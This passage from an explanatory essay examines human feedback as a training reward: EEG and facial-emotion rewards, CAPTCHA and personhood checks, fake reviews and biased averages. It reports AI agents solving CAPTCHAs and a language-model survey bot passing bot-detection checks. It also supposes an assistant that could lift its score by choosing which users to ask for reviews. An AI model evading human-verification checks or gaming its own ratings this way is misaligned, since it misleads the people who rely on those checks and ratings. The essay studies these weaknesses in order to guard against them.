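where p is the decoder's estimate that the viewer perceived an error. If p is 0.8, the reward is 0.2, and if p is 0.1, the reward is 0.9. They add this to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. On its own, the formula would reward anything that fails to provoke an error response, including whatever a robot does while its viewer is daydreaming.

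Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move a can past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with EEG feedback, 54% with a detailed hand-written reward, and none with only rewards for success and penalties for collisions. They call the EEG result comparable to that of the hand-written reward, which is generous, though results varied so much between runs that the gap is uncertain.

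A more serious problem is that nobody watched this arm. The EEG came from an older public dataset, in which 12 people had watched a real robot make errors, and the researchers replayed it during the simulation. The paper doesn't describe how they matched the recordings to the arm's moves. They also judged the arm's path by its distance from a path they had defined themselves. The experiment is decent evidence that a learning algorithm can cope with a signal as noisy as EEG. It can't show that the arm learned anybody's preferences, since no one had any preferences about how it moved. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment with the same figures, so it is not a second confirmation.

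### The claim to measure satisfaction directly

These studies use bodily signals to teach a particular task. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, proposes a reward for social behaviour in general, in the spirit of Hibbard's proposal to maximise human happiness. His Social Reward Function is

r = k₁(w₁ · x₁) + k₂(w₂ · x₂)

Here x₁ is a list of scores for emotions such as happiness, fear and anger, estimated from the face, and x₂ is a similar list estimated from the voice. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how positively or negatively each emotion counts, and k₁ and k₂ set how much the face and the voice matter. The designer chooses all of these, and so still has to put numbers on values, such as how many units of anger cancel one unit of happiness.

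Kingsford argues that most AI objectives, such as clicks, are only proxies for satisfaction, which "can now be (effectively) directly measured". He suggests adding up each person's reward over time and then applying a curve, so that relieving misery counts for more than pleasing someone who is already content. Society would debate the shape of the curve, and AI systems could then safely optimise the total. He is optimistic mainly because humans and great apes built stable, cooperative groups while judging each other's feelings only from outward signs.

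His test results don't support the claim. The face model matched the label on 69% of test photographs, but the three speech models did so on only about a third of their recordings. He also ran the whole function on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube interviews, debates, hearings and similar scenes, each with a human rating of how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The function's output had a correlation of 0.49 with the ratings, which accounts for roughly a quarter of their variation. It often misclassified neutral but excited speech as fear or anger, as with a comedian talking aggressively on his podcast. The ratings were also an observer's opinion of a clip, which may differ from how satisfied the people in it were. Pandemic restrictions prevented a trial with people and robots.

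Kingsford concedes that the function is "still a proxy". He worries that a robot might score well by constantly surprising people or making them laugh nervously, and leaves this problem to future work. The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because people who read faces also know much about the situation. In Kingsford's own examples, an observer knows that an actor isn't really grieving and that someone grimacing at the gym may be enjoying it.

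He also wants people not to know that their reactions are being used, so that they react naturally. The Mario experiment shows why. But Cui and colleagues list recording reactions without consent as a possible misuse of their method. Designers have no right to the data without permission, even though people who are asked for it may put on a reaction.

### How much a face gives away

A facial expression is a good sign of an emotion if people usually make it when they feel that emotion and seldom make it otherwise. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and distinctive expressions. Viewers' judgements of the photographs also varied with context. The result for happiness is encouraging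 for designers who want to measure satisfaction, but the actors were trying to convey an emotion, and hotel guests usually aren't.

Other research finds more information in the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good evidence that facial expressions carry some information about emotion. But a reward requires an accurate reading of one guest at one moment, and a pattern that is real across tens of thousands of videos can still be a poor guide to that.

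Kingsford restricted his function to simple expressions because he thought that evolution had made them common to everyone. Yet *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which reports two studies in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces. Those studies were about how people read expressions, so they don't show that the Hadza smile for different reasons, but they do cast doubt on the annotators' labels. If annotators' readings depend on their culture, then 69% accuracy means agreement with one culture's readings, and the error will be larger for some people than for others.

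More sensors might help. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that people express emotion with the whole body and in context, and that "not everything is in the face". A system could add posture, voice and pulse to the camera data, but it would still need labels and a way to identify what the person was reacting to, since a guest may be frowning at the room, her phone or her husband.

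The experiments mostly avoided that difficulty by giving people one thing to watch. The researchers also used tasks whose right answers they already knew, so they could label reactions and check the results. Nobody has such an answer for whether someone chose the right career or should have moved closer to her parents, and there is no single moment when a camera could record her reaction.

Unpleasant things that are good for people are also a problem. Kingsford argues that discomfort is worthwhile only if it leads to better feelings later, so a reward added up over a long enough time will still favour hard exercise. Even if he is right about this, the system would have to keep recording someone for years and trace a smile back to a training session she had hated. He leaves open how far a system could learn to do this, and the Mario agent used only immediate feedback.

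## Checking that a real person gave the rating

The booking formula counts a review only when vᵢ is 1, so the booking site has to decide which reviewers are people. It can't see who is typing, only the text, clicks and other data the reviewer sends, and a program can send those too.

One kind of evidence a site can ask for is a personhood credential, a digital pass that an organisation gives once to each person, who can then use it without revealing their name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *Personhood credentials* because they considered the older checks too weak, too intrusive or both.

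| Check | What a pass is evidence of | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle meant for people | Who it was, and how many other accounts they hold |
| Code sent to a phone | The reviewer has access to a phone number | Whether a person is using it, and how many numbers she has |
| Identity document with a selfie | The pictures match each other | Whether the pictures are genuine |
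| Iris scan in person | A human eye that had not enrolled before | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Personhood credential | An issuer enrolled a person and gave her only one credential | Who is using it now |

One person can easily get several phone numbers and email addresses, so these don't show that two accounts belong to two people. Document checks seem stronger, but Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI systems could already produce images that pass some of them. Document checks also collect too much information, because a site that only needs to confirm that a user is a person also gets the user's name and date of birth.

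### CAPTCHAs in 2025 and 2026

A CAPTCHA is useful only if people pass it much more often than machines do. In May 2025 the gap was still wide on newer, interactive kinds, where the user drags pieces or clicks objects in order. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI agents on 225 such puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3%. The best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model to operate a browser, solved 40.0%, and an agent using the older GPT-4o solved 5.7%. The researchers left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because basic recognition software could already handle them.

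Machines had overtaken people on some of the older kinds of CAPTCHA. *MCA-Bench* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, after training on 20 kinds. The model read 98.5% of distorted words correctly, compared with 84.0% for people, and picked the right squares from a three-by-three grid 96.0% of the time, compared with 88.0%. On another character test it managed only 32.0%, against 92.0% for people. CAPTCHAs therefore range from fairly good checks to ones that turn away a larger share of people than of programs.

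By February 2026, AI models could also solve some of the interactive puzzles. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every example of an animal-selection puzzle and 80% to 90% of a harder logic puzzle called Bingo. They then designed 27 new types. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, while GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to selection, because the team kept the types that models failed and people could solve. That is a sensible way to design a CAPTCHA, but it means the low score doesn't show how well later models will do.

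*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90.0% on clean web pages and 79.2% on cluttered ones. It solved 62.0% on harder versions of five of the types. A stricter check, used on eight types, accepted an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted a proper solution. Under this check, Claude's score on those eight types fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 45.0%. Checking how a puzzle is solved helps for now, but the published tables give no scores for people, and a check that rejects most machines may also reject a guest with an unsteady hand.

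### When most attempts are automated

Liu and colleagues argue that even a 50% pass rate for machines is a critical failure, because a single break-in can expose sensitive data. With ratings, one false review among thousands barely moves the average. The share of accepted reviews that are false matters more, and it depends on how many programs try to pass the check as well as how good the check is.

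Suppose a check passes 99% of people and 1% of automated attempts. It is natural to conclude that 99% of the accepted reviews come from people, but that is true only if people and programs try equally often. If there are 100 automated attempts for every person, then 1,000 people come with 100,000 automated attempts. The check accepts 990 of the people and 1,000 of the automated attempts, so just over half of the accepted reviews are automated. In general,

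automated share = n × m / (h + n × m)

where h is the pass rate for people, m is the pass rate for automated attempts, and n is the number of automated attempts per person. The table uses the imaginary check and two pairs of measured pass rates.

| Check | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary check (h = 99%, m = 1%) | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues' new puzzles (98.8%, 5.9%) | 6% | 37% | 86% |
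| Luo and colleagues' puzzles (93.3%, 40.0%) | 30% | 81% | 98% |

If the 990 real guests give a hotel three stars on average and the 1,000 programs all give it five, the average rises from 3.0 to 4.0. An assistant that compares hotels by their averages would then recommend it over a hotel with a 3.9 average from real guests alone.

A better check lowers m. Cutting m to 0.1% would bring the automated share at n = 100 back down to 9%, but automated attempts are easy to make, and whoever runs them can respond by making ten times as many. A site can instead limit how many reviews it accepts from one person. To do that, it must recognise a person who returns under another account, which no CAPTCHA can do.

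### Enrolment, uniqueness and anonymous proof

Personhood credentials are meant to make such a limit possible without telling the site who anyone is. They rely on two things that Adler and colleagues say AI systems cannot do: pass as a person in the physical world and break modern cryptography.

A hotel guest would first enroll with an issuer, such as a government office that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. At least part of the evidence she gives has to come from an encounter in the real world. She might appear in person, or show a passport that she once had to appear in person to get.

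The issuer then checks that it hasn't given her a credential before. With tax numbers, it can look hers up in a list. The check is harder with biometrics. An iris system, for example, has to compare her with everyone already enrolled. World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans irises with a device called the Orb and issues a World ID.

Comparing one person with so many others makes small error rates important. If f is the chance that two different people's irises match by mistake, and N people have already enrolled, then a newcomer's chance of a false match is

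1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the false match rate per comparison, f, were one in a billion, about 1% of honest newcomers would be mistaken for people who had already enrolled in a scheme with 10 million members. With a billion members, 63% would. Matching a traveller's face to her passport takes only one comparison, so a system can do that very accurately and still be unreliable at checking that nobody has enrolled twice. A large iris scheme needs either an extremely low f or a good way for people to appeal.

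Once the guest has her credential, she can use it on the booking site. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential. The site also needs to notice if she signs up twice, so she appears there under a pseudonym. One common way to make it is

pseudonym = H(secret, site)

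where the secret never leaves her phone and H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret and the same site always give the same result, so a second account would show up as a repeat. On another site she gets an unrelated pseudonym, and the two sites can't connect them. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

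One proposal would let several issuers operate side by side, each giving a person no more than one credential. If a site accepts five issuers, one person might hold five accounts. The proposal allows this looser limit because a single issuer for everyone would have too much power over who can take part online. For ratings, this trade-off seems reasonable, since five false reviews from one person do far less harm than five thousand.

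### AI answers in surveys and crowd work

Researchers who pay people to answer questions online have already had to deal with machine answers. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Those workers were people using the chatbots of the time to help with a writing task.

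Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a program could complete a whole survey by itself. He built one around OpenAI's o4-mini and gave it an age, income, education level and other traits, drawn at random in line with census estimates. He repeated each main experiment 300 times, with new traits each time. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

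Its answers were also consistent with each other. Its higher-income personas reported higher rents, and those over 65 reported grown-up children and no hours at children's sports events. When a question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Its weak point was factual knowledge, because it named 74.8% of American state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

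Westwood's study shows that a program can produce a convincing survey response, but it doesn't measure how many programs are doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) press this point in *Reply to Westwood*. They argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his results independently. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, another used to advise it, and the journal that published his study rejected their reply. Their distinction is still a good one, but a count of such programs on real platforms was missing.

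In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 tests for detecting AI agents into a survey. They gave it to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them. The researchers kept five that people rarely failed, and flagged anyone who failed at least one. This flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person. On the platforms, the share flagged ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% in a sample from Mechanical Turk.

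Those figures may include people, because someone who pastes in an answer she looked up can also fail, and they may miss better agents that passed. An agent whose designer knew all five tests did escape detection, though the designer left one of them, a CAPTCHA service, out of the contest. Zhang and colleagues doubt that such agents are common, since this one cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That reasoning is less reassuring for hotel reviews than for surveys, because a five-star review may be worth far more than $6.23 to the hotel.

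The suspect answers also changed a result. The last survey question asked respondents to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk sample as a whole therefore looked much more tolerant of AI use than the people tested in person, with an average of 2.33 against 0.86. After the researchers removed everyone flagged, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A company that used the raw ratings as a reward would have trained its system partly on AI-generated answers.

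### Verified people with borrowed opinions

Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", and its low failure rate suggests that its checks keep most autonomous agents out. But the checks can't stop a verified person from asking a chatbot what to write. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. People copy and paste for other reasons too, so this doesn't prove that they used AI. But Westwood cites a 2024 sample from the same platform in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests may miss this kind of help.

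The same thing could happen when people compare a chatbot's replies for RLHF. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer reply A if they read both, but a third of all raters have an AI model choose for them, and it always picks B. Then only 40% of the recorded choices are for A (two-thirds of 60%), and the reward model learns that B is better. This could happen even if every rater had passed an identity check and an audit of their documents found nothing wrong.

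A verified person can also let someone or something else use her account. Adler and colleagues expect that if one credential can unlock any number of accounts, "authentication farms" will appear, where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI systems. They compare this to the existing practice of paying people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. They propose capping the number of accounts per credential and requiring holders to verify themselves again at intervals. These measures limit the scale of the problem, but a person who rents out her only account can still verify herself each time she is asked.

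Some delegation is intentional. Adler and colleagues list as a benefit that a person could use her credential to vouch for an AI assistant, to show a website that the assistant acts for a real person. A review from such an assistant would carry a valid credential even if the guest had never read it. A site that wants the guest's own opinion needs a rule against delegated reviews and a way to enforce it, and the credential provides neither.

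### Exclusion and privacy

Every check excludes some real people. If 16% of people misread a distorted word, a site that allows one attempt loses about one honest review in six, and probably more from people with poor eyesight. Charging for an account discourages bots, but Adler and colleagues point out that the fee is hardest on people with low incomes. World enrols only adults, and a scheme based on passports or tax numbers excludes people who have neither.

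World also shows why an anonymous proof doesn't settle the privacy question. According to Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*, the company says its system stores no names, government IDs, images or biometric templates. But a uniqueness check has to compare each new iris with something derived from the earlier ones, so the system must keep some data from each scan.

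Kenya's data protection authority found that World's parent company, Tools for Humanity, had scanned Kenyans' irises without first making the legally required risk assessment. It also ruled that the company had violated the requirement that people give such data voluntarily, because it gave them its Worldcoin cryptocurrency for registering. Biometric Update reports that Tools for Humanity has since deleted the biometric data it collected in Kenya. The cryptography that protects people when they later use their credentials can't make up for a lack of free consent when they enrolled.

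Having no anonymous option may be worse, however. Adler and colleagues fear that, as AI accounts multiply, institutions without one will demand legal identity instead and link it to everything a person does online. This matters a great deal for someone rating a chatbot's advice about her illness or marriage, but hardly at all for a hotel reviewer, whose name the booking site usually has from her payment.

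### Letting verified people set an AI's goals

Some proposals for deciding what AI systems should aim at also include checks that participants are real people. When the American communications regulator asked for public comments on net neutrality in 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million. Adler and colleagues suggest that personhood credentials could stop bots from flooding public consultations in this way, including those on how AI systems should behave.

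One scheme sketched on a web forum would go further by having people around the world, verified by something like World ID, vote on goals with definitions and end dates, such as reducing malaria by a certain percentage. Other participants would predict which policies would achieve each goal, and whether people would approve of a policy right after its adoption and 1, 10 and 100 years later. An AI system would train continuously on these predictions and on the approvals as they came in. The author thinks this would make deception harder because the system would always face another vote.

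The end dates are sensible because they stop the system from pursuing one target for ever. The distant votes are less useful than they seem, because a vote due in 100 years can't correct anything today. Until then, the system can learn only from people's guesses about it. Verification would limit each person to one vote, but it wouldn't ensure that people voted seriously. Adler and colleagues recall an online poll to name a new flavour of Mountain Dew, in which "Hitler did nothing wrong" was among the leading options. Verification would weaken a small group of pranksters, but it wouldn't help if enough real people voted for the joke.

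PoHA, Reppo Labs' scheme for paying people to judge AI outputs, applies a similar idea to training data. Its "network-verified" label is only a vendor's claim, because the company's introduction to PoHA doesn't explain how the network establishes that a contributor is a person or has only one account. Because the protocol pays for answers, contributors have a reason to let a language model answer for them. A model can easily produce an answer even to questions that Reppo Labs says only real people can judge, such as which answer sounds more human.

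## Paid reviews, missing reviewers and misleading averages

Even if the booking site's checks worked perfectly, so that every review came from a different real guest who had paid for a room, the assistant's score could still be badly wrong. Hotels can pay guests for praise, and guests who write reviews may differ from those who don't. An average can also hide a group of people who do badly, even when every guest leaves an honest rating.

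### Refunds for five stars

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how Amazon sellers buy praise from real customers, whom they recruit in private Facebook groups. The researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day in 2020, with roughly 16,000 members each. A member buys a seller's product on Amazon at full price and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds her through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a cash commission, averaging $6.24.

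A paid reviewer buys the product and the seller refunds her outside Amazon, so Amazon labels her review "Verified Purchase". Sellers also ask her to find the product by keyword search instead of following a link, to wait ten days before posting, and to write at length and add photos. They accept only people with an American Amazon account and a history of reviews. In many cases the reviewer has never used the product or even opened it. The label is still correct, since it covers only the purchase.

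Proof of purchase should at least make fake reviews expensive, since the seller gives away a product each time. He and colleagues calculate how many extra genuine sales it takes to pay for one fake review:

Q = (1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

Here λ is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, τ is sales tax (6.56%), F is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (8% in some categories). Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. One fake review costs the seller about $19.40 and each extra sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost after 2.4 extra sales. The seller of a better-made rival that has the same price but costs $20 to make would need 8.1 extra sales, so buying fake reviews pays better for the seller of the worse product.

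This could be even cheaper for hotels. If a room would have stood empty, refunding the whole stay costs the hotel little more than cleaning and the booking site's commission.

The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and the products' average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, while sales stayed higher for longer and dropped after the recruiting stopped. Advertising or price cuts could have caused some of the rise in sales. To rule this out, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk, which meant some sellers had paid for reviews but got no boost from them. Comparing these products with the rest showed that the fake reviews themselves raised sales.

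After sellers stopped paying for reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose, even for new products, and the complaints focused on quality. This is evidence against some economists' defense of paid reviews as advertising that might help a good new product get noticed. If that were the main use, ratings should hold up once the payments end. Most of the products were also not new. Half had been on sale for at least five months when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, and they already averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products.

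Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, and the deletions seemed well targeted, but they took more than 100 days on average. A late deletion still helps later shoppers, but it does much less for an AI system that has already trained on the review, because the company would have to notice the deletion and retrain the system.

### The American rule and its enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024, according to Legal Reader's *Fake Reviews Are Now a Federal Offense*. The rule also bans undisclosed reviews by insiders and their relatives, rewards for reviews that express a particular opinion, and the suppression of negative reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. Offering a refund in exchange for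 five stars is illegal under this rule, even when the reviewer is a real customer.

Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had sent warning letters to ten companies but had alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). It brought more cases in 2026. In April it accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of using reviews by its own staff and offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. The final order sets a $4 million judgment but requires the company and its principals to pay only $750,000 because they can't pay the rest.

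In May the Department of Justice filed a complaint against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as thousands of local repair firms. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* says the owners, staff and relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews themselves and bought more. According to the FTC, the company used these reviews to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. This works because ratings are averaged, so a firm with ten one-star reviews can reach 4.0 by adding thirty invented five-star ones.

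Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two cases from October. Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, allegedly paid rideshare drivers to photograph its paperwork in different places and post reviews as if it had served customers there. The FTC brought two counts against it under the rule. GovAssist, a passport service, allegedly advertised fabricated reviews. The FTC brought no counts against it under the rule, because the provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold them, and the complaint doesn't identify who wrote or bought GovAssist's.

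There were only a handful of cases in two years, while each Facebook group in this market carried 568 requests a day. The maximum fine would deter a seller who expects to make ten dollars from a fake review only if she thinks her chance of paying it is above about one in 5,300. She may well think the chance is lower, particularly if she is abroad. Of the sellers whom He and colleagues could trace through American trademark records, 84% were in China.

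The business that collects reviews can also distort them. In November 2026 the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims about deliveries, suppliers and reviews. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the FTC's allegation that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy" but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews of items that customers had returned. Shein admits no liability, and *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews* (ConsumerAffairs) notes that a judge must still approve the deal. If the allegations are right, a system trained on the published reviews would miss the opinions of customers who disliked their clothes enough to return them.

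Even an honest review can end up on the wrong product. The FTC accused the supplement maker Bountiful of merging Amazon listings so that some of its products took on the ratings of others. According to Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company ‘Hijacked’ Amazon reviews to boost sales*, the company paid $600,000 but said it hadn't deceived shoppers. Checking the reviewers would not have revealed the problem, because they were real customers reviewing a different product.

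### Reviews written by AI

A real customer who has an AI model write her review may post descriptions of experiences she never had. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service, alleging that its tool produced detailed reviews whose specifics had no relation to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. If a hotel guest enters "nice hotel" and posts the result, her five stars may be sincere while the praise for the breakfast is invented. An assistant that learns only from stars would be unaffected, but one that reads reviews to learn what guests like would treat the invented praise as evidence.

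The FTC's order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews, but the agency set the order aside in December 2025. According to Mondaq, the agency considered the complaint legally inadequate and the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The rule on fake reviews still covers AI-written reviews attributed to customers who don't exist, according to Legal Reader, so a business that posts them can still be liable.

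The campaign group TINA.org also suspects AI in the TruHeight case. Its article *FTC Takes TruHeight’s Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs* describes thousands of fabricated reviews by "employees or AI chatbots". A reader usually can't tell which of the two wrote a review. These cases show that AI can produce plausible false detail with little effort, but they are poor evidence of how common fake reviews written by AI are.

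### Why the reviewers aren't typical

Star ratings on shopping sites tend to cluster at five, with a smaller cluster at one. A likely reason is that writing a review takes effort, and people with strong feelings are more willing to make it. Suppose 1,000 guests would rate a hotel as in the table below, and that delighted and furious guests are the most likely to post reviews.

| Opinion | Guests | Share who review | Reviews |
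| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 stars | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 4 stars | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| 3 stars | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| 2 stars | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 star | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Only a fifth of the guests hold an extreme opinion, but they write 56% of the reviews. The average rating also rises from 3.5 among all guests to 3.77 among reviewers, because more guests are delighted than furious. People also choose products they expect to like, so those who would have hated a product often never rate it.

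Furious people don't always post reviews. Some have left the site, and others have reasons to keep quiet. Digital Forensics allegedly refused refunds unless customers signed agreements not to criticise it, and sent unhappy customers to fake complaint websites that never published anything.

Suppose an assistant has 900 satisfied users, who would each give it four stars, and 100 users it has harmed, who would each give it one. The true mean is (900 × 4 + 100 × 1) / 1,000 = 3.7. If 20% of the satisfied users and 2% of the harmed ones write reviews, there are 180 four-star reviews and two one-star reviews. The score is then 722 / 182, or about 3.97, even though every review is honest. An assistant that chose which users to remind about reviews could learn to raise its score this way without improving its service.

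Collecting more reviews doesn't help. Write a for each person's chance of leaving a review and s for the stars she would give. With many users, the gap between the score and the true mean is

gap = Cov(a, s) / mean(a)

The covariance, Cov(a, s), is positive when happier people are more likely to review and negative when unhappier people are. Here it is 0.0486 and the mean chance of reviewing is 0.182, which gives a gap of 0.27 stars. The number of users isn't in the formula, so the gap would be the same with ten million users as with a thousand. If 10% of the satisfied users and 40% of the harmed ones wrote reviews, the score would instead be too low, at 3.08. The designer can't tell from the reviews alone whether the score is too high or too low.

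In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that more data doesn't remove such errors. They argue that training AI on observed human behaviour usually means training it on a self-selected sample, and they cite many errors known from survey research. Some people are missing from the list a survey samples from, others refuse to answer, and those who do answer may agree too readily or favour the first option they see. Their position paper doesn't measure how large these errors are in any AI system.

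### Asking a random sample

Instead of relying on volunteers, designers can survey people chosen at random, as Facebook does about Reels. This stops the most eager reviewers from selecting themselves. It also lets designers see how many people ignored the question, which voluntary reviews don't reveal.

But inviting users at random doesn't make those who respond a random sample. If the designer invites half of the 1,000 users and they respond at the same rates as before, the expected score is still about 3.97. She has to get more of the harmed users to respond, perhaps by paying everyone a fixed amount whatever rating they give. If 60% of the content users and 40% of the harmed users then respond, the score falls to 3.79, much closer to the truth.

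She could also correct for missing reviews by giving more weight to groups that seldom respond. If she knew the original response rates, she would count each satisfied reviewer as five people and each harmed one as fifty, which would bring the mean back to 3.7. In practice she seldom knows who was harmed, since that is part of what she is trying to find out. There is also about a 13% chance that none of the 100 harmed users would write a review, which would leave her with no harmed reviewers to weight.

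Rodemann and colleagues prefer to base AI systems on explicit principles where possible, because they think people are better at stating rational principles than at acting on them. This avoids the problem of missing reviewers, but somebody has to choose the principles, and people began collecting ratings because values are hard to write down.

### What an average does to a minority

Now suppose everybody answers honestly. A booking assistant has to choose between a plain hotel and a grand one for 100 conference attendees. All of them would give the plain hotel four stars. The grand hotel has a steep staircase and no lift, so 80 people would give it five stars and the 20 who can't manage the stairs would give it one. Its average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so an assistant that picks the highest average books the grand hotel.

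If a share p of people give one star and everyone else gives five, the average is 5 − 4p, which stays above 4 as long as p is below a quarter. The assistant can therefore give almost one person in four the worst possible result and still choose correctly by its own measure.

| Way of combining the ratings | Plain hotel | Grand hotel | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.2 | Grand |
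| Median | 4 | 5 | Grand |
| Votes in a direct comparison | 20 | 80 | Grand |
| Share giving at least four stars | 100% | 80% | Plain |
| Lowest rating | 4 | 1 | Plain |

The ratings don't determine which of these rules is right. Using the lowest rating protects the people who can't climb the stairs, but it also lets one guest who hates everything decide for the other 99. Choosing a rule means deciding how much one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and a company that uses the average has made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

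Choosing between two options by vote can be harsher on a minority than comparing their average ratings. If 60 people loved the grand hotel and 40 couldn't use it, its average would be 3.4, well below the plain hotel's, but it would still win the vote. A reward model trained on those votes would favour the grand hotel, because votes don't measure how much anyone loses.

A minority is even worse off when the same people lose out every time. Over ten conferences, the grand hotel would average 4.2 whether the 20 people who struggled with the stairs were different each time or always the same. If they were different, the burden could be spread so that everyone had two bad stays and eight good ones, but if they were the same, those 20 people would have ten bad stays each. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to keep track of who gave each rating.

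A star also doesn't mean the same thing to everyone. One guest gives one star because she can't reach her room, and another because he dislikes the wallpaper. Proof of personhood can limit each of them to one rating, but it can't put their complaints on a common scale. The designer could let ratings go down to −10 for serious harm. If the 20 people who can't climb the stairs gave −10, the grand hotel's average would drop to 2.0, below the plain hotel's. But the guest who dislikes the wallpaper could also give −10, and he has an incentive to once he knows that a lower rating moves the average more.

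### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Instead of forcing everyone's preferences into one reward function, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping a small set of them. Each function in the set has a weight, and the weights add up to one. For any two replies, the total weight of the functions that prefer A should match the share of people who prefer A. They call this pairwise calibration and measure the error as

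error = average of (p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of people who prefer A and p̂ is the total weight of the functions that do. If 75% of people want a short answer and 25% a long one, two functions with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 match perfectly. A single function must favour one answer outright, so even the better choice misses by 0.25, an error of 0.0625.

A set with one function per person would also match perfectly, but it would be far too large to use. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed to reach a given average error is proportional to one divided by that error, however many people there are. They also prove that finding a perfectly matching set is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption of computer science. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the disagreement the earlier ones failed to capture.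 In their experiments, the resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single function.

A company then trains a separate version of the chatbot on each function. It can show users several versions' answers, let them pick a version, or choose one at random according to the weights. With random choice, three replies in four would be short and one long. That reflects the population well, but someone who always wants a long answer would be disappointed three times out of four.

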